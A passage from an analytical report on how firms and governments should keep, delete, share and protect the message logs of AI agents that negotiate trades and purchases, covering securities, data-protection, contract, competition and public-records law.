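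The other retention periods serve regulators. ESMA's *Article 16 Organisational requirements*, the MiFID II text published by the EU's securities regulator, requires firms to keep enough records for authorities to supervise them and enforce the law. eCFR's *Daily trading records* requires swap dealers to keep enough records to reconstruct each trade. Swaps are contracts in which two parties exchange payments, often tied to interest rates. The AI Act's logs are for monitoring a system in use, which helps explain their much shorter minimum retention period.

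The six-month minimum doesn't yet apply to the uses the Act lists as sensitive. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the law now postpones those duties until December 2, 2027. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* points out that the retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so it may be longer than six months.

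### One trade, several clocks

Suppose the adviser and the dealer made their bond trade on March 2, 2026, under New York law. The dealer may delete the six messages on March 2, 2029, but must keep its ledger entry, which shows the price of 98.60, until March 2032. The adviser's fiscal year ends in December, so it must keep its messages until December 31, 2031. If payment was due on March 3, 2026, and the adviser paid too little, the dealer has until March 2032 to sue. From March 2029 until then, the dealer could lawfully have a record of the price but none of how its agent reached it.

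Swaps can leave a longer gap between when the bargaining records may be deleted and when the terms may be. The CFTC's general rule, in eCFR's *Regulatory records; retention and production*, sets different retention periods for the two, and eCFR's *Records; retention and inspection* (2012) applies that rule to swap dealers. If two agents agree on a ten-year swap, the dealer must keep the terms for 15 years but the written bids for only five. If the agents bargained by voice, the dealer could delete the recordings after a year. Treating voice and text differently is not justified when agents bargain, since software can turn speech into text at almost no cost.

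MiFID II's retention period is easier to apply. ESMA's *Recording of telephone conversations and electronic communications* (2016) explains that a firm may delete a record after five years unless a regulator has asked for it by then. Such a request can extend the period to seven years at most. A legal hold for a lawsuit can delay deletion further.

A firm that is both a broker-dealer and an adviser seems to face both a three-year and a five-year retention period for the same message. SIFMA cites this as a reason to adopt three years for everyone. But under the adviser rule in the eCFR, a record kept in compliance with Rule 17a-4 also counts as compliant if it is substantially the same as the record the adviser rule requires. This wording may already let such a firm keep some records for only three years, though a cautious firm would probably keep them for five anyway.

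### When European law requires deletion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, including employees' names in business messages. Article 5 lets a firm keep such data in identifiable form only as long as the firm's purpose requires. The GDPR doesn't set a period, so the firm has to work one out. Article 17 also lets people ask a firm to erase their data, for example when the firm no longer needs it. The firm can refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for legal claims.

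Suppose the dealer is in Frankfurt and the adviser in New York. The dealer's agent includes the name and phone number of a trader, Anna Keller, in its offer at 98.60. To decide how to route questions, it has also loaded her calendar into its model's context (the text a model receives before it answers). The calendar shows she was on sick leave the week before. In 2028 Keller leaves the dealer and asks both firms to erase her data.

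The dealer normally has a month to respond. It can refuse to erase the offer until March 2, 2031, because MiFID II probably requires it to keep the message for five years. But the calendar probably isn't a communication under MiFID II, because nobody sent it to the adviser, and its health information has extra protection under the GDPR. The dealer should have deleted the calendar long before Keller asked, and ideally should never have given it to the agent.

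After March 2031, the dealer needs another reason to keep Keller's name. A dispute over the price would be a good reason, but the mere possibility of a lawsuit is a weaker one. Her name adds little to the proof that the agent offered 98.60, so the dealer could remove the name and keep the price.

The adviser in New York must keep its copy until December 31, 2031. The GDPR probably doesn't apply to the adviser directly if it has no European office and doesn't serve or monitor people in Europe. But the dealer needed a legal basis for sending Keller's data abroad. If the firms used the European Commission's standard contract clauses, the adviser has promised to delete personal data it no longer needs. Its duty to keep records under American law is a good reason to delay deletion, although the GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member-state law. When the dealer erases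 Keller's name, it must normally tell the adviser, so it needs a record of which counterparties received the name.

The firms could avoid most of this by sending a code, such as "trader 417", and leaving the list of names with the dealer. The adviser rule in securities law similarly lets advisers identify clients by code in their records. When the dealer no longer needs to know who trader 417 was, it can delete that line of the list without changing either log.

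### Deleting text without breaking the log

In a simple hash chain, an auditor can't recompute a deleted message's fingerprint, so the deletion looks like tampering. Engineers can avoid this in several ways.

The first is to store the text outside the chain. The firm adds a random number to each message, computes a fingerprint of the two together, and chains only the fingerprints. In a toy version, the firm writes the offer at 98.60 as 9860, adds the random number 3177 to get 13,037, and keeps the last three digits, 037, as the fingerprint. If the previous link was 225, the firm multiplies it by 7, adds 37 to get 1,612, and again keeps the last three digits, so the next link is 612. The firm later deletes both the message and the random number. An auditor can still check that 225 and 037 lead to 612, but can't recover the price, because every possible price gives 037 with some random number.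 A real system would use a much longer random number.

Another method is to encrypt each negotiation with its own key and destroy the key when the retention period ends. Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including backups and copies on write-once storage, which cannot be erased. The keys take up little space. At an assumed 10,000 negotiations a day, three years would require about 11 million 32-byte keys, or about 350 megabytes. But the records can still be decrypted if a copy of the key is overlooked, and destroying the key does not affect the counterparty's readable copy.

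Redaction suits Keller's request best. The firm fingerprints each field of a message separately and combines the fingerprints in a small Merkle tree. It can then delete the name and its random number while still proving that the price and amount are unchanged.

With any of these methods, the firm should add an entry that records what it deleted, when, and under which policy, but not the deleted content itself. Otherwise, an outsider can't distinguish a scheduled deletion from a suspicious one.

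None of these methods lets a firm delete a required record early. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), which supplements MiFID II, requires a format that doesn't allow anyone to alter or delete the original. Destroying the only decryption key in year two would violate that requirement, just as erasing the disk would.

### Whether a fingerprint is still personal data

European regulators have generally said that personal data still falls under the GDPR after it is hashed or encrypted. Their joint working party wrote in 2014 that hashed data usually remains personal, because attackers can guess the original, just as they could guess the adviser's ceiling. An attacker with a staff list would soon match a plain fingerprint of "Anna Keller" to her name. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the working party, took a similar view of data on blockchains in draft guidelines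 in April 2025.

A harder question is whether the log still contains personal data after the firm deletes the text and the random number. France's regulator, the CNIL, said in 2018 that destroying the secret behind a keyed fingerprint has nearly the same effect as erasure, but it did not call the two equivalent. The Board's draft also accepts that deleting data held off a blockchain can make what remains on it anonymous, depending on what else could identify the person. If the log still shows that the message came from a desk with only one trader, deleting her name does little to make the record anonymous.

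Whether data is personal can also depend on who holds it. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data can be personal for an organization that can identify the people concerned but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of doing so. By that reasoning, a timestamp authority that receives only a properly randomized fingerprint probably holds no personal data, while the dealer holds personal data for as long as it keeps the message.

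### Volume and cost

The messages themselves are cheap to store. If a large company's agents conduct 10,000 negotiations a day, each with 40 messages of 2 kilobytes, they produce 400,000 messages and 0.8 gigabytes a day, or about 0.9 terabytes in three years.

If the company also stores the model context for every message, assumed to be 200 kilobytes each, that would add 80 gigabytes a day, or about 88 terabytes in three years. At an assumed storage price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing three years of messages would cost about $18 a month, and storing three years of context about $1,750 a month. Rule 17a-4 also requires a backup system or equivalent redundancy, which could double both costs.

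Much of the context is repeated, because the model receives the same instructions with every message. If 190 of the 200 kilobytes stay the same throughout a negotiation, the company can store them once and save only what changes. The context then takes up 590 kilobytes per negotiation instead of 8,000, and 5.9 gigabytes per day instead of 80. An auditor would need software that can reliably reassemble the full context.

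Storage cost is therefore a weak reason to delete agents' messages and a moderate reason to delete context. Searching the archive, protecting it and having lawyers review it can cost far more than storing it.

### SIFMA's figures on over-retention

A survey that SIFMA sent the SEC in May 2026 has the most detailed recent figures on the cost of keeping business messages. Large firms reported keeping 28 million communications on a typical weekday, and several smaller firms kept from hundreds of thousands to more than a million. Broker-dealers, including those also registered as advisers, spent from $80,000 to about $37 million a year on storage. Firms used from 3 to more than 50 vendors to capture messages. SIFMA also reports that 44% of firms had never permanently deleted communications they had decided they didn't need to keep, even where they had a policy for destroying documents.

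Firms told SIFMA that keeping only messages to or from registered staff would cut the volume by 15% to 45%. Narrowing the rule for internal messages, partly by excluding automated and "bot-generated" ones, would cut it by 10% to 45%. Advisers estimated that shortening the retention period to three years, when in practice it is often six, could cut their annual cost by up to half.

SIFMA, which wants the rules narrowed, doesn't say how many firms responded to its informal surveys, so the 44% could be four firms out of nine. It also miscalculates when it says large firms keep over 1 trillion communications a year, because 28 million on each of 250 working days makes 7 billion. The surveys don't show how many of the stored messages the rules required firms to keep, so they can't be used to measure over-retention.

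The SEC's own estimate is hardly more convincing, because it looks too low for the large firms most likely to use agents. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Extension* (2025), SEC staff drew on their experience and conversations with the industry to put the average broker-dealer's storage cost at about $5,000 a year, or $16.5 million for all 3,298 firms. One firm in SIFMA's survey reported spending more than twice that total, though its figure may include messages that no rule requires it to keep.

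The direction of SIFMA's finding is still plausible. After the off-channel penalties, a firm risked much more by deleting a required message than by keeping a useless one. AI now gives firms another reason to keep everything. In InvestmentNews' *AI gives reason for advisors to keep client records longer* (2026), the head of a compliance software company argues that longer histories will improve firms' AI models. In the same article, the head of an archiving company estimates that more than 90% of advisory firms still delete data after five years. Both sell products to these firms, and neither offers data. For personal data covered by the GDPR, a vague hope that old messages will be useful for AI is not enough reason to keep them.

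### Different periods for terms and reasoning

A single retention period for all records is easy to administer because nobody has to classify them, and software can't delete an approval too soon by misclassifying it. SIFMA's three-year proposal has this advantage, though it covers only communications. But for agents' complete logs, any uniform period would be too short for contracts or too long for reasoning traces, which can contain personal data that nobody meant to collect.

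The CFTC's swap rules already set different periods for terms and bargaining. Applied to agents, a tiered schedule might look like this:

| Material | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, confirmations, approvals and limits | 7 years after the contract ends | Outlasts a six-year limitation period |
| Agent's standing instructions, model version and settings | 7 years after the last contract made under them ends | One copy can explain thousands of trades |
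| Fingerprints, receipts and deletion entries | As long as the records they protect | Useless without them, and the reverse is partly true |
| Reasoning traces and full context | 90 days, or at least 6 months for high-risk systems in the EU | Most price mismatches appear within days |

These periods are a matter of judgment, and personal details in the long-lived records may have to be deleted earlier. At the volumes assumed above, keeping messages for seven years from each negotiation would take 2 terabytes, and keeping context for 90 days would take another 7.2 terabytes. Keeping both for seven years would take 206 terabytes.

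The main objection to deleting traces early is that some faults take a long time to notice. An adviser might discover after a year that its agent had been overpaying slightly on every trade, and by then the traces that could explain why would have been deleted. Rule 17a-4, in the eCFR, lets brokers regenerate certain reports on unusual account activity instead of storing them, but rerunning an agent can't reliably recreate its traces.

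The adviser could reduce this risk by keeping the traces of a random 1% of negotiations for several years. With the assumed figures, the sample would add 0.8 gigabytes a day, as much as all the messages add. The software should also extend the retention period automatically when two firms' confirmations disagree, an agent exceeds its limit or a counterparty complains.

The software has to sort records as it writes them. If a manager's approval is recorded only in a reasoning trace, it will be deleted with the trace after 90 days, so the approval of 98.50 needs its own entry from the start.

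## Who should hold the records, and who may read them?

So far the adviser and the dealer have each kept their own records of the bond trade. They could also keep them jointly or have a third party keep them. The choice affects who could tamper with the records, what a hacker could steal, and how easily a regulator could see both sides of the trade.

### Four ways to keep the record

In the simplest arrangement, each firm keeps its own log. The firms could also exchange signatures and receipts for every message, so that they hold matching copies. They could send their messages to a neutral custodian, such as a marketplace or a specialist archive. Or a law could require all firms to report their agents' negotiations to a central system.

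| Arrangement | Who can cheat | Who pays | What a breach exposes | How a regulator gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm keeps its own log | Either firm, by editing its copy before anyone asks for it | Each firm, for its own storage | One firm's messages with all its counterparties, and its agent's private instructions | It asks both firms and matches the logs itself |
| Matching signed copies | The two firms together, but neither alone | Each firm, for storage and signing | Much the same as with separate logs | It can get all six messages from either firm |
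| Neutral custodian | The custodian, or a firm that never sends it a message | Both firms, through fees | The negotiations of every customer | It asks the custodian, if it has power over it |
| Central reporting | A firm that reports falsely, or an official who misuses the data | The industry or taxpayers | The activity of the whole market | It already has the data |

Matching copies take little more storage than separate logs, because each firm already stores the messages it sends and receives. For the large company that exchanges 400,000 messages a day, receipts of 467 bytes each, the size in Figuera's test, would add about 0.19 gigabytes to each day's 0.8 gigabytes of text.

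Matching copies also help a regulator that oversees only one of the firms. If the dealer's counterparty were a manufacturer, the SEC could get all six messages from the dealer, three of them signed by the manufacturer, without needing any power over the manufacturer. The SEC still couldn't see what the manufacturer had told its agent.

A custodian is most useful when one firm might go out of business or delete its copy. But a custodian may have reason to favor a dealer that makes thousands of trades a day over an adviser that makes a few a week, because the dealer is a more valuable customer. The adviser should therefore keep its own copy to check against the custodian's. Encrypting the messages so that only the two firms could read them would limit the damage from a breach, but a regulator would then have to ask one of the firms for the key, which removes much of the benefit of going to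 a custodian.

Matching signed copies are probably the best of these arrangements for two firms that already have a contract. Each firm can catch the other's tampering, and hackers get no new target. The firms still have to agree on who may see their agents' private instructions.

### What electronic data interchange settled by contract

Companies have faced a similar problem with electronic data interchange (EDI), in which their computers exchange orders, invoices and other documents in an agreed format, often without a person reading them. Trading partners used contracts to settle what each had to store and what its records would prove. Schmandt cites a 1990 American model contract and a 2012 European one for electronic invoices. The car industry's own model contract, Odette's *Model EDI Agreement* (2010), defines a data log as "a full chronological record" of what one party's computer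 sent and received.

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 19 October 1994* (1994) urged companies to use the European Model EDI Agreement, which it printed with a commentary. The agreement binds only firms that sign it, and they add a technical annex to suit their systems.

Article 8 requires each party to store a complete, chronological and unaltered record of all the EDI messages in a transaction. The parties must keep it for as long as their national laws require, and for at least three years after the transaction is complete. Counting from completion suits long contracts better than counting from the date of each message. According to the commentary, three years is a bare minimum, and most member states required longer, usually seven or ten years.

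The sender must store each message as transmitted, and the receiver must store it as received. The European Commission explains that a digital signature can be checked only against the transmitted format. The parties must also be able to print the messages in readable form, so they have to keep any software needed to read them. In the bond trade, each firm would have to store the original A2A messages, even if it also converted them into entries in its trading system.

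Under Article 4, the parties agree that records kept in line with the agreement are admissible in court and prove the facts in them "unless evidence to the contrary is adduced", though national law can limit this. A firm therefore does not have to defend its records merely for being electronic, and whoever disputes a record must produce evidence against it. But the clause covers both firms' records equally. If the adviser's log showed the dealer offering 98.40 and the dealer's log showed 98.60, each would be evidence against the other, and the agreement has no rule for choosing between them.

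Instead, the agreement is designed to catch errors before anyone acts on them. A sender can request an acknowledgment, and the receiver may not act on the message until it has sent one. The acknowledgment confirms that the receiver's software has checked the message's syntax and meaning. If none arrives within one business day, the sender can notify the receiver and treat the message as void. A day is far too long for agents that finish negotiating in six seconds, but the annex can set a shorter limit.

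This check works because an EDI message is one that computers can process "automatically and unambiguously". An order form with an empty price field would fail it. "Agreed at the last level" is ordinary language, and each firm's software could interpret it, but did so differently. EDI is therefore a good precedent for storing messages and using them as evidence, but is less useful for messages that two agents can interpret differently.

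### What the UN's model law adds

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts laws that countries can adopt, approved a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and has published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, and it doesn't require anyone to keep logs. It matters here mainly because it makes some records more valuable.

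Under Article 5, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what the software did. Article 7 determines who the software's actions are attributed to. The parties can agree on a procedure, for example that any message with the dealer's registered signature counts as the dealer's. Otherwise, an action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The dealer couldn't escape the trade by saying its agent had acted on its own, but someone would need a record of which key signed the acceptance.

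Article 8, an exception that countries may leave out, bars a firm from relying on the other side's action if the other side couldn't reasonably have expected it and the firm knew or should have known this. Suppose a fault made the dealer's agent offer the bond at 9.84 instead of 98.40. The adviser should have realized something was wrong, so it couldn't hold the dealer to the price. The real dispute is harder for the dealer, because 98.40 was an ordinary price and the adviser had no obvious reason to doubt it. To use Article 8, a firm might have to produce its agent's instructions and test results to show what it could have expected.

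The model law's drafters considered requiring firms to disclose information about their systems but left that to other laws. The guide lists operation logs among the information that could make automated contracting more transparent. UNCITRAL also acknowledges that the parties may be unable to get such information when a third party runs the system and the law protects the information from disclosure. A firm that wants to see its counterparty's logs without suing should therefore secure that right in the contract, since the model law does not override such terms.

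### Clauses for an agent agreement

The adviser and the dealer could agree on the following terms before their agents first connect. The terms draw on the EDI agreement and the model law, but the periods and deadlines are suggestions.

1. Each firm will keep the exact text of every message between the two agents, with its IDs, times, signatures and receipts. Each will also keep its own agent's instructions and approvals, which remain private.
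2. A message with a firm's registered signature is that firm's message, even if its agent disobeyed instructions. The other firm may not take advantage of a mistake it should have noticed.
3. If the two logs differ on the wording of a message, the version with the sender's valid signature prevails. If neither version has one, neither log prevails.
4. A trade is final only when both firms have signed a confirmation that states the price and quantity. A firm's own booking doesn't prove what the other firm accepted.
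5. In a dispute, each firm will give the other its copies of the relevant messages and receipts within five business days. An independent auditor may read the private instructions but may report only whether each agent acted within them.
6. Each firm will keep the messages for seven years after the resulting contract ends, or after the last message if there is no contract. It will give the other its deletion schedule and 30 days' notice before shortening it. It will report any lost messages within two business days and stop deleting relevant records once either firm gives notice of a dispute.
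7. Each firm is responsible for the suppliers it uses to send or store messages, and for any supplier it requires the other firm to use.
8. Each firm may give the records to its regulators. The duties to store records and keep them confidential continue after this agreement ends.

A dealer with more bargaining power might propose a simpler third clause, under which its own log always prevails. That would be easy to apply, but it would reward a dealer that altered its log. It would also decide the bond dispute in the dealer's favor because of how the dealer's software had interpreted "the last level". For this reason, the third clause covers only the wording of messages, and the fourth covers the price.

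The auditor in the fifth clause keeps the adviser's price limit from the dealer. The dealer would learn whether the adviser's agent had authority to pay 98.60, but not that the limit was 98.50. However, a dealer that disputed many trades at different prices could work out the limit from the answers. To discourage this, the firms could restrict audits to trades above a certain value or make the losing side pay for them.

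The sixth clause requires notice only of changes and losses. Routine deletions under the agreed schedule are expected, and reporting every deletion would be impractical for a company that holds 10,000 negotiations a day.

The seventh clause follows Article 11 of the EDI agreement, which makes a firm liable for a company it hires to transmit, log or process messages. If the dealer insists that the adviser use a particular archive and the archive loses the sixth message, the dealer is responsible. But the EDI agreement excludes indirect damages, so the adviser might recover nothing for losing a client over the dispute.

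Such a contract is most useful where no recordkeeping rule applies. For the manufacturer and its box supplier, it may be the only reason either has to keep the agents' messages. The dealer couldn't use it to reduce its duties under Rule 17a-4.

Two agents that meet for the first time can't rely on a contract signed beforehand. UNCITRAL found that companies used automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk deals and under agreed frameworks, but it expected the practice to spread to firms with no earlier agreement. A marketplace could address this by requiring its users to accept standard terms on records before their agents trade.

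### Central reporting and its costs

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) shows how long it can take regulators to get the records of a whole market in one place. In 2012 the SEC ordered the stock and options exchanges and FINRA to build it, because investigators had to piece together trading from many incompatible sources. The exchanges and FINRA declared it complete in July 2024.

According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the consolidated audit trail (CAT) collects each order's origin, routing, changes, cancellation and execution. Every firm that handles an order gives it an identifier, and the system links these identifiers so that regulators can follow the order from start to finish. The task is much like matching the adviser's log with the dealer's, but for a market that produced 154 trillion events in 2024.

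The CAT covers stocks and options, so it would not have recorded the bond trade. FINRA collects prices of completed corporate bond trades in a separate system called TRACE. The dealer would have reported a sale at 98.60, and the adviser would have reported nothing if it isn't a FINRA member. TRACE would contain the dealer's version of the price but not the messages that led to it.

In 2016 the SEC estimated that running the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges and FINRA initially approved a budget of $248 million for 2025, then $156 million for 2026 after cost-cutting. The SEC attributes much of the increase to higher trading volumes. The CAT was originally planned for about 14.6 trillion records a year, less than a tenth of the 2024 total. At that 2024 volume, the 2025 budget comes to about $1.60 per million records. Central reporting can be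 very expensive even when each record costs little, because nobody can leave out the records that will never matter.

Who should pay has also been disputed. In 2025, a federal appeals court threw out one plan for dividing the costs, and in March 2026 the industry challenged the next one.

### Privacy objections and the SEC's new proposal

The original plan required the CAT to hold investors' names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers. The American Securities Association, which represents regional financial firms, argued that collecting such data violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches because the government was gathering information on millions of people it didn't suspect of anything. Another lawsuit, in Texas, challenges the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all. In February 2026 the court agreed to keep that case on hold until July.

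The SEC removed the personal data in stages and made the change permanent in January 2026. This weakens the objection but doesn't end it, because regulators can still use a coded identifier to follow one customer's trades across several brokers, then ask a broker for the name. The SEC asked the public how to stop an official from using the CAT to target someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus".

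On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The proposal would repeal Rule 613, which makes the exchanges and FINRA run the CAT (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Under a new Rule 17a-26, the exchanges, FINRA and the broker-dealers would report substantially the same data directly to the SEC or a company it chose. Congress, rather than the industry, would pay for the system. The plan is supposed to save more than $100 million a year. That is nearly two thirds of the 2026 budget, so the SEC may be measuring the savings against an earlier year's costs.

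Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC will take comments until January 25, 2027. Under the proposal, firms would also have to keep logs of their clock checks for three years. SIFMA (2026) supports direct SEC control. So does the American Securities Association, even though it calls the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", according to Randall. SEC control would make one agency accountable for the data, but it would leave just as much data in one place. It could also strengthen the constitutional objection, because the government would collect the records itself.

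A central archive of agents' negotiations would be harder to protect than the Consolidated Audit Trail. The SEC could remove investors' names from that system because they were in separate fields. An agent might mention a client's name, a firm's financial trouble or an employee's illness in the middle of a sentence, and software would have to find it. But central reporting has a clear advantage in exposing patterns across many firms. For example, an agent might ask 20 dealers for prices it never intended to accept, to influence what they charged others. Each dealer would see only one failed negotiation, but a central system could detect the pattern from the time, price, bond and firm in each message, without storing the text.

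Regulators could also leave the records with the firms and request them as needed. The SEC already does this through its "electronic blue sheets", which brokers return within 10 business days. The sheets cover only completed trades, and they also pose a privacy risk. One commenter told the SEC that a single response could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers. For agents' messages, requests still seem the better starting point, because the records of most negotiations would never leave the two firms.

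### Records on a vendor's servers

A request for a firm's records works only if the firm can and will answer it. Many broker-dealers keep their records on servers owned by a cloud company or an archiving service, so Rule 17a-4(i) requires the vendor to file a written undertaking with the SEC. In the traditional version, the vendor acknowledges that the records belong to the broker-dealer and promises to let the SEC examine them and to supply copies promptly.

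SIFMA wants the SEC to abolish this requirement. It says cloud companies generally can't open their customers' records, which makes the storage more secure, and some refuse to sign the undertaking. If a company refuses, the broker must do without the service or break the rule by using it. SIFMA also says the SEC can already compel the broker and its executives to produce records, and has rarely if ever used an undertaking to get them from a vendor.

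The point about access is a good objection to the traditional undertaking, but SIFMA's letter doesn't discuss the milder version that the rule has offered since 2022 to brokers that can reach their electronic records without the vendor's help. In that version, the vendor promises only to assist the SEC as far as it can and not to obstruct it. SIFMA is right that investment advisers have no undertaking requirement, but it overstates its case in saying that nobody else does, because Rule 18a-6 has a similar one for dealers in some swaps.

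Rule 17a-4(f) requires a broker with electronic records to have someone promise regulators access if the broker fails to provide it. Until the 2022 amendment, this had to be an outside company that could download the records. The broker may now name a senior executive as its designated officer instead, as long as the executive can get the records personally or through a specialist on staff. Naming an officer means one fewer company has access to everything the broker stores. But it doesn't replace the vendor's undertaking under Rule 17a-4(i), and an officer is less useful than an outsider if the broker is hiding something or has collapsed.

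The milder undertaking, in which the vendor promises the SEC not to block its access to the records, seems worth keeping for the same reason. The SEC would want that promise if the dealer went bankrupt and stopped paying for its archive.

AI agents could bring new vendors under this rule. If the six messages are stored only on the servers of the company that supplies the dealer's agent, that company is arguably keeping required records and should file an undertaking, even if neither firm has thought of it as a recordkeeper. The dealer can avoid this by promptly copying every message to an archive whose operator has already signed an undertaking.

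### Trade secrets and negotiating limits

Whoever holds the records, few people should be able to read all of them. The law generally protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A firm that lets counterparties read its agent's instructions without a duty of confidentiality could lose that protection. The EDI agreement offers a simple model. The receiver must keep confidential any message that the sender marks as confidential, and must impose the same duty on anyone it passes the message to.

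Some secrets stay useful to dealers longer than others. The ceiling of 98.50 is worth much less once the adviser has bought its bond, but an instruction to open 0.30 below the ceiling and then raise the bid by 0.20 would help every dealer the adviser meets afterwards. Even without the instructions, a dealer that read 100 of the adviser's past negotiations could probably work out the pattern. Access to messages should therefore cover only the trade in dispute.

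Regulators normally have a right to see secrets that competitors have no right to see, and courts can restrict who reads the records that litigants hand over. Records that a firm gives to a government agency may fall under public access laws, so the firm should ask for confidential treatment when it submits them.

### Records in another country

Some countries have blocking laws, which forbid companies from sending certain records to foreign authorities or courts except through official channels. France has had one since 1968. China's Data Security Law requires government approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. In the EU, Article 48 of the GDPR limits the effect of foreign orders for personal data unless the orders are based on an international agreement.

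Suppose the dealer is in Paris and the adviser in New York. If an American court ordered the dealer to produce its log, the dealer could break French law by obeying and risk sanctions in the United States by refusing. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that a foreign blocking law doesn't by itself prevent an American court from ordering production. Judges weigh both countries' interests, among other things. A regulator can often avoid the conflict by asking its foreign counterpart to get the records.

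Matching signed copies make the conflict less likely. The adviser's copy in New York would contain all six messages with the dealer's signatures, so the SEC might not need anything from Paris, though the dealer's instructions to its agent would still be only in France. If a custodian stored both firms' messages in a third country, a third set of laws could apply. The two firms should at least choose the country in their contract instead of leaving it to the custodian.

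### When competitors can read one another's prices

The adviser and the dealer are buyer and seller, so they can normally compare their logs of a trade without raising competition concerns. The danger arises when competing dealers can read one another's negotiations. Suppose five dealers use the same custodian, which offers a service for comparing their agents' performance, and each can see that a rival opened at 98.80 and dropped to 98.60 after a single bid. Their agents could all learn to hold out longer, and buyers would pay more even though no one had proposed fixing prices.

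Competition law in the United States and the EU can prohibit competitors from exchanging such information, including through a third party. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a software company, alleging that landlords had shared private rental data through its pricing tools and used the tools to avoid competing. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, any private data RealPage used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. A supplier could create a similar problem by training one negotiating agent on the current logs of several competing dealers, even if no dealer opened another's log.

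A custodian should let each firm read only its own trades, and should publish only old or combined figures. Similarly, officials may use data from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) only for surveillance and regulation, although an exchange may still make commercial use of the data it reported. Auditors need restrictions too, because an auditor who inspects several dealers' agents could carry prices from one dealer to another.

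## What changes when the agents act for governments?

Public records law mostly avoids the uncertainty in the securities rules about whether software can send a "communication", because the law depends on whether information documents public business, whoever or whatever created it. The Federal Records Act defines records for US federal agencies in the U.S. Code's *Definition of records* (section 3301 of title 44). They include "all recorded information, regardless of form or characteristics", that an agency makes or receives in connection with public business. The information counts only if the agency has kept it, or has good reason to keep it, as evidence of its decisions and activities or for its informational value.

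Until 2014 the legal definition of a federal record listed books, papers, maps, photographs and "machine readable materials". Congress replaced the list with "recorded information", and neither version requires a human author. The Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, can decide whether something is a record, and that decision binds every federal agency. The Archivist could therefore settle in one decision whether AI agents' messages are federal records.

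### A purchasing agent buys chairs

Suppose a federal agency's AI agent bargains with a supplier's agent for 500 office chairs. A contracting officer, who has authority to sign contracts for the government, sets a ceiling of $420 per chair. The supplier's agent opens at $450, the agency's agent bids $390, and after two more rounds they settle on $410 per chair, or $205,000 in total.

The most relevant official advice is the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued in August for "existing" uses of AI. The guidance lists five common uses: researching a topic, summarizing documents, drafting, transcribing or summarizing meetings, and revising text. None involves bargaining with another organization's agent, so applying the guidance to the chairs is an inference. The National Archives may issue more guidance as new uses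 emerge.

Under the guidance, using an AI platform doesn't in itself create a federal record. Whether the material is a record depends on factors such as whether the agency relied on it in a decision, shared it with others or needs it for legal reasons. The messages about the chairs meet all of these tests, since they went to another company and led to a contract. The guidance also defines "made" to include information created by "agencies, agency employees, or contractors", and an agency can create information through its software. The agency would very probably have to keep the messages.

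Whether reasoning traces count as records is less certain. According to the National Archives, an audit trail that stays in an AI system isn't a record, but it becomes one if the agency captures it and uses it, for example in an investigation. Nor does an agency necessarily "receive" information that an outside platform passively stores. This gives agencies a reason to leave awkward material on a vendor's server, although the statute also covers information that an agency should have preserved but didn't. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies insulate their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions.

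The agency's duty is clearer than the investment adviser's in one respect, because federal agencies must make records of their decisions and "essential transactions" as well as keep the records they already have. If the contracting officer approved the $420 ceiling by phone, someone would probably have to write down the approval.

The supplier also benefits from that approval. The US Supreme Court held in 1947 that people who deal with the government bear the risk that its representative lacks authority, even if the representative appears to have it. If the real ceiling had been $400, the supplier might have no enforceable contract at $410. It should therefore ask for the contracting officer's signature before it ships the chairs.

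### How long the agency keeps the bargaining

Federal agencies can destroy records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Under the guidance, agencies apply the schedule that fits a record's content, and the use of AI is secondary. The general schedule requires agencies to keep purchase records for six years after final payment.

An agency that wanted to delete the bargaining messages sooner might call the early offers "intermediary" records, which it may destroy once they have led to a later record, here the contract. But that category excludes records that provide evidence of decision-making, and the offers show how the agency arrived at $410. The agency also could not easily call the offers "transitory", a category for records it needs for less than 180 days, because the National Archives' *Recordkeeping Requirements for Records Created on Third-Party Messaging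 Applications* (2025) excludes messages that provide evidence of financial or legal rights from that category. The agency should keep the whole exchange with the contract.

Some public bodies have stricter rules for their staff's use of AI. ExecutiveGov reports that in August 2025 the US Army told its system owners to retain all user interactions with AI tools, including prompts, as official records. King County, in Washington state, treats prompts and outputs about county business as public records. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* leaves agencies to decide what to keep according to risk, but warns that AI systems generally make poor recordkeeping systems. These rules are useful precedents for agents, but they are harder to apply to agents' messages because they don't mention them.

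### The 20-day rule

The U.S. Code's *Disclosure requirement for official business conducted using non-official electronic messaging accounts* (section 2911) also requires a federal officer or employee who sends a record from a non-official account to copy an official account at the time or forward a complete copy to one within 20 days. An intentional violation is grounds for discipline.

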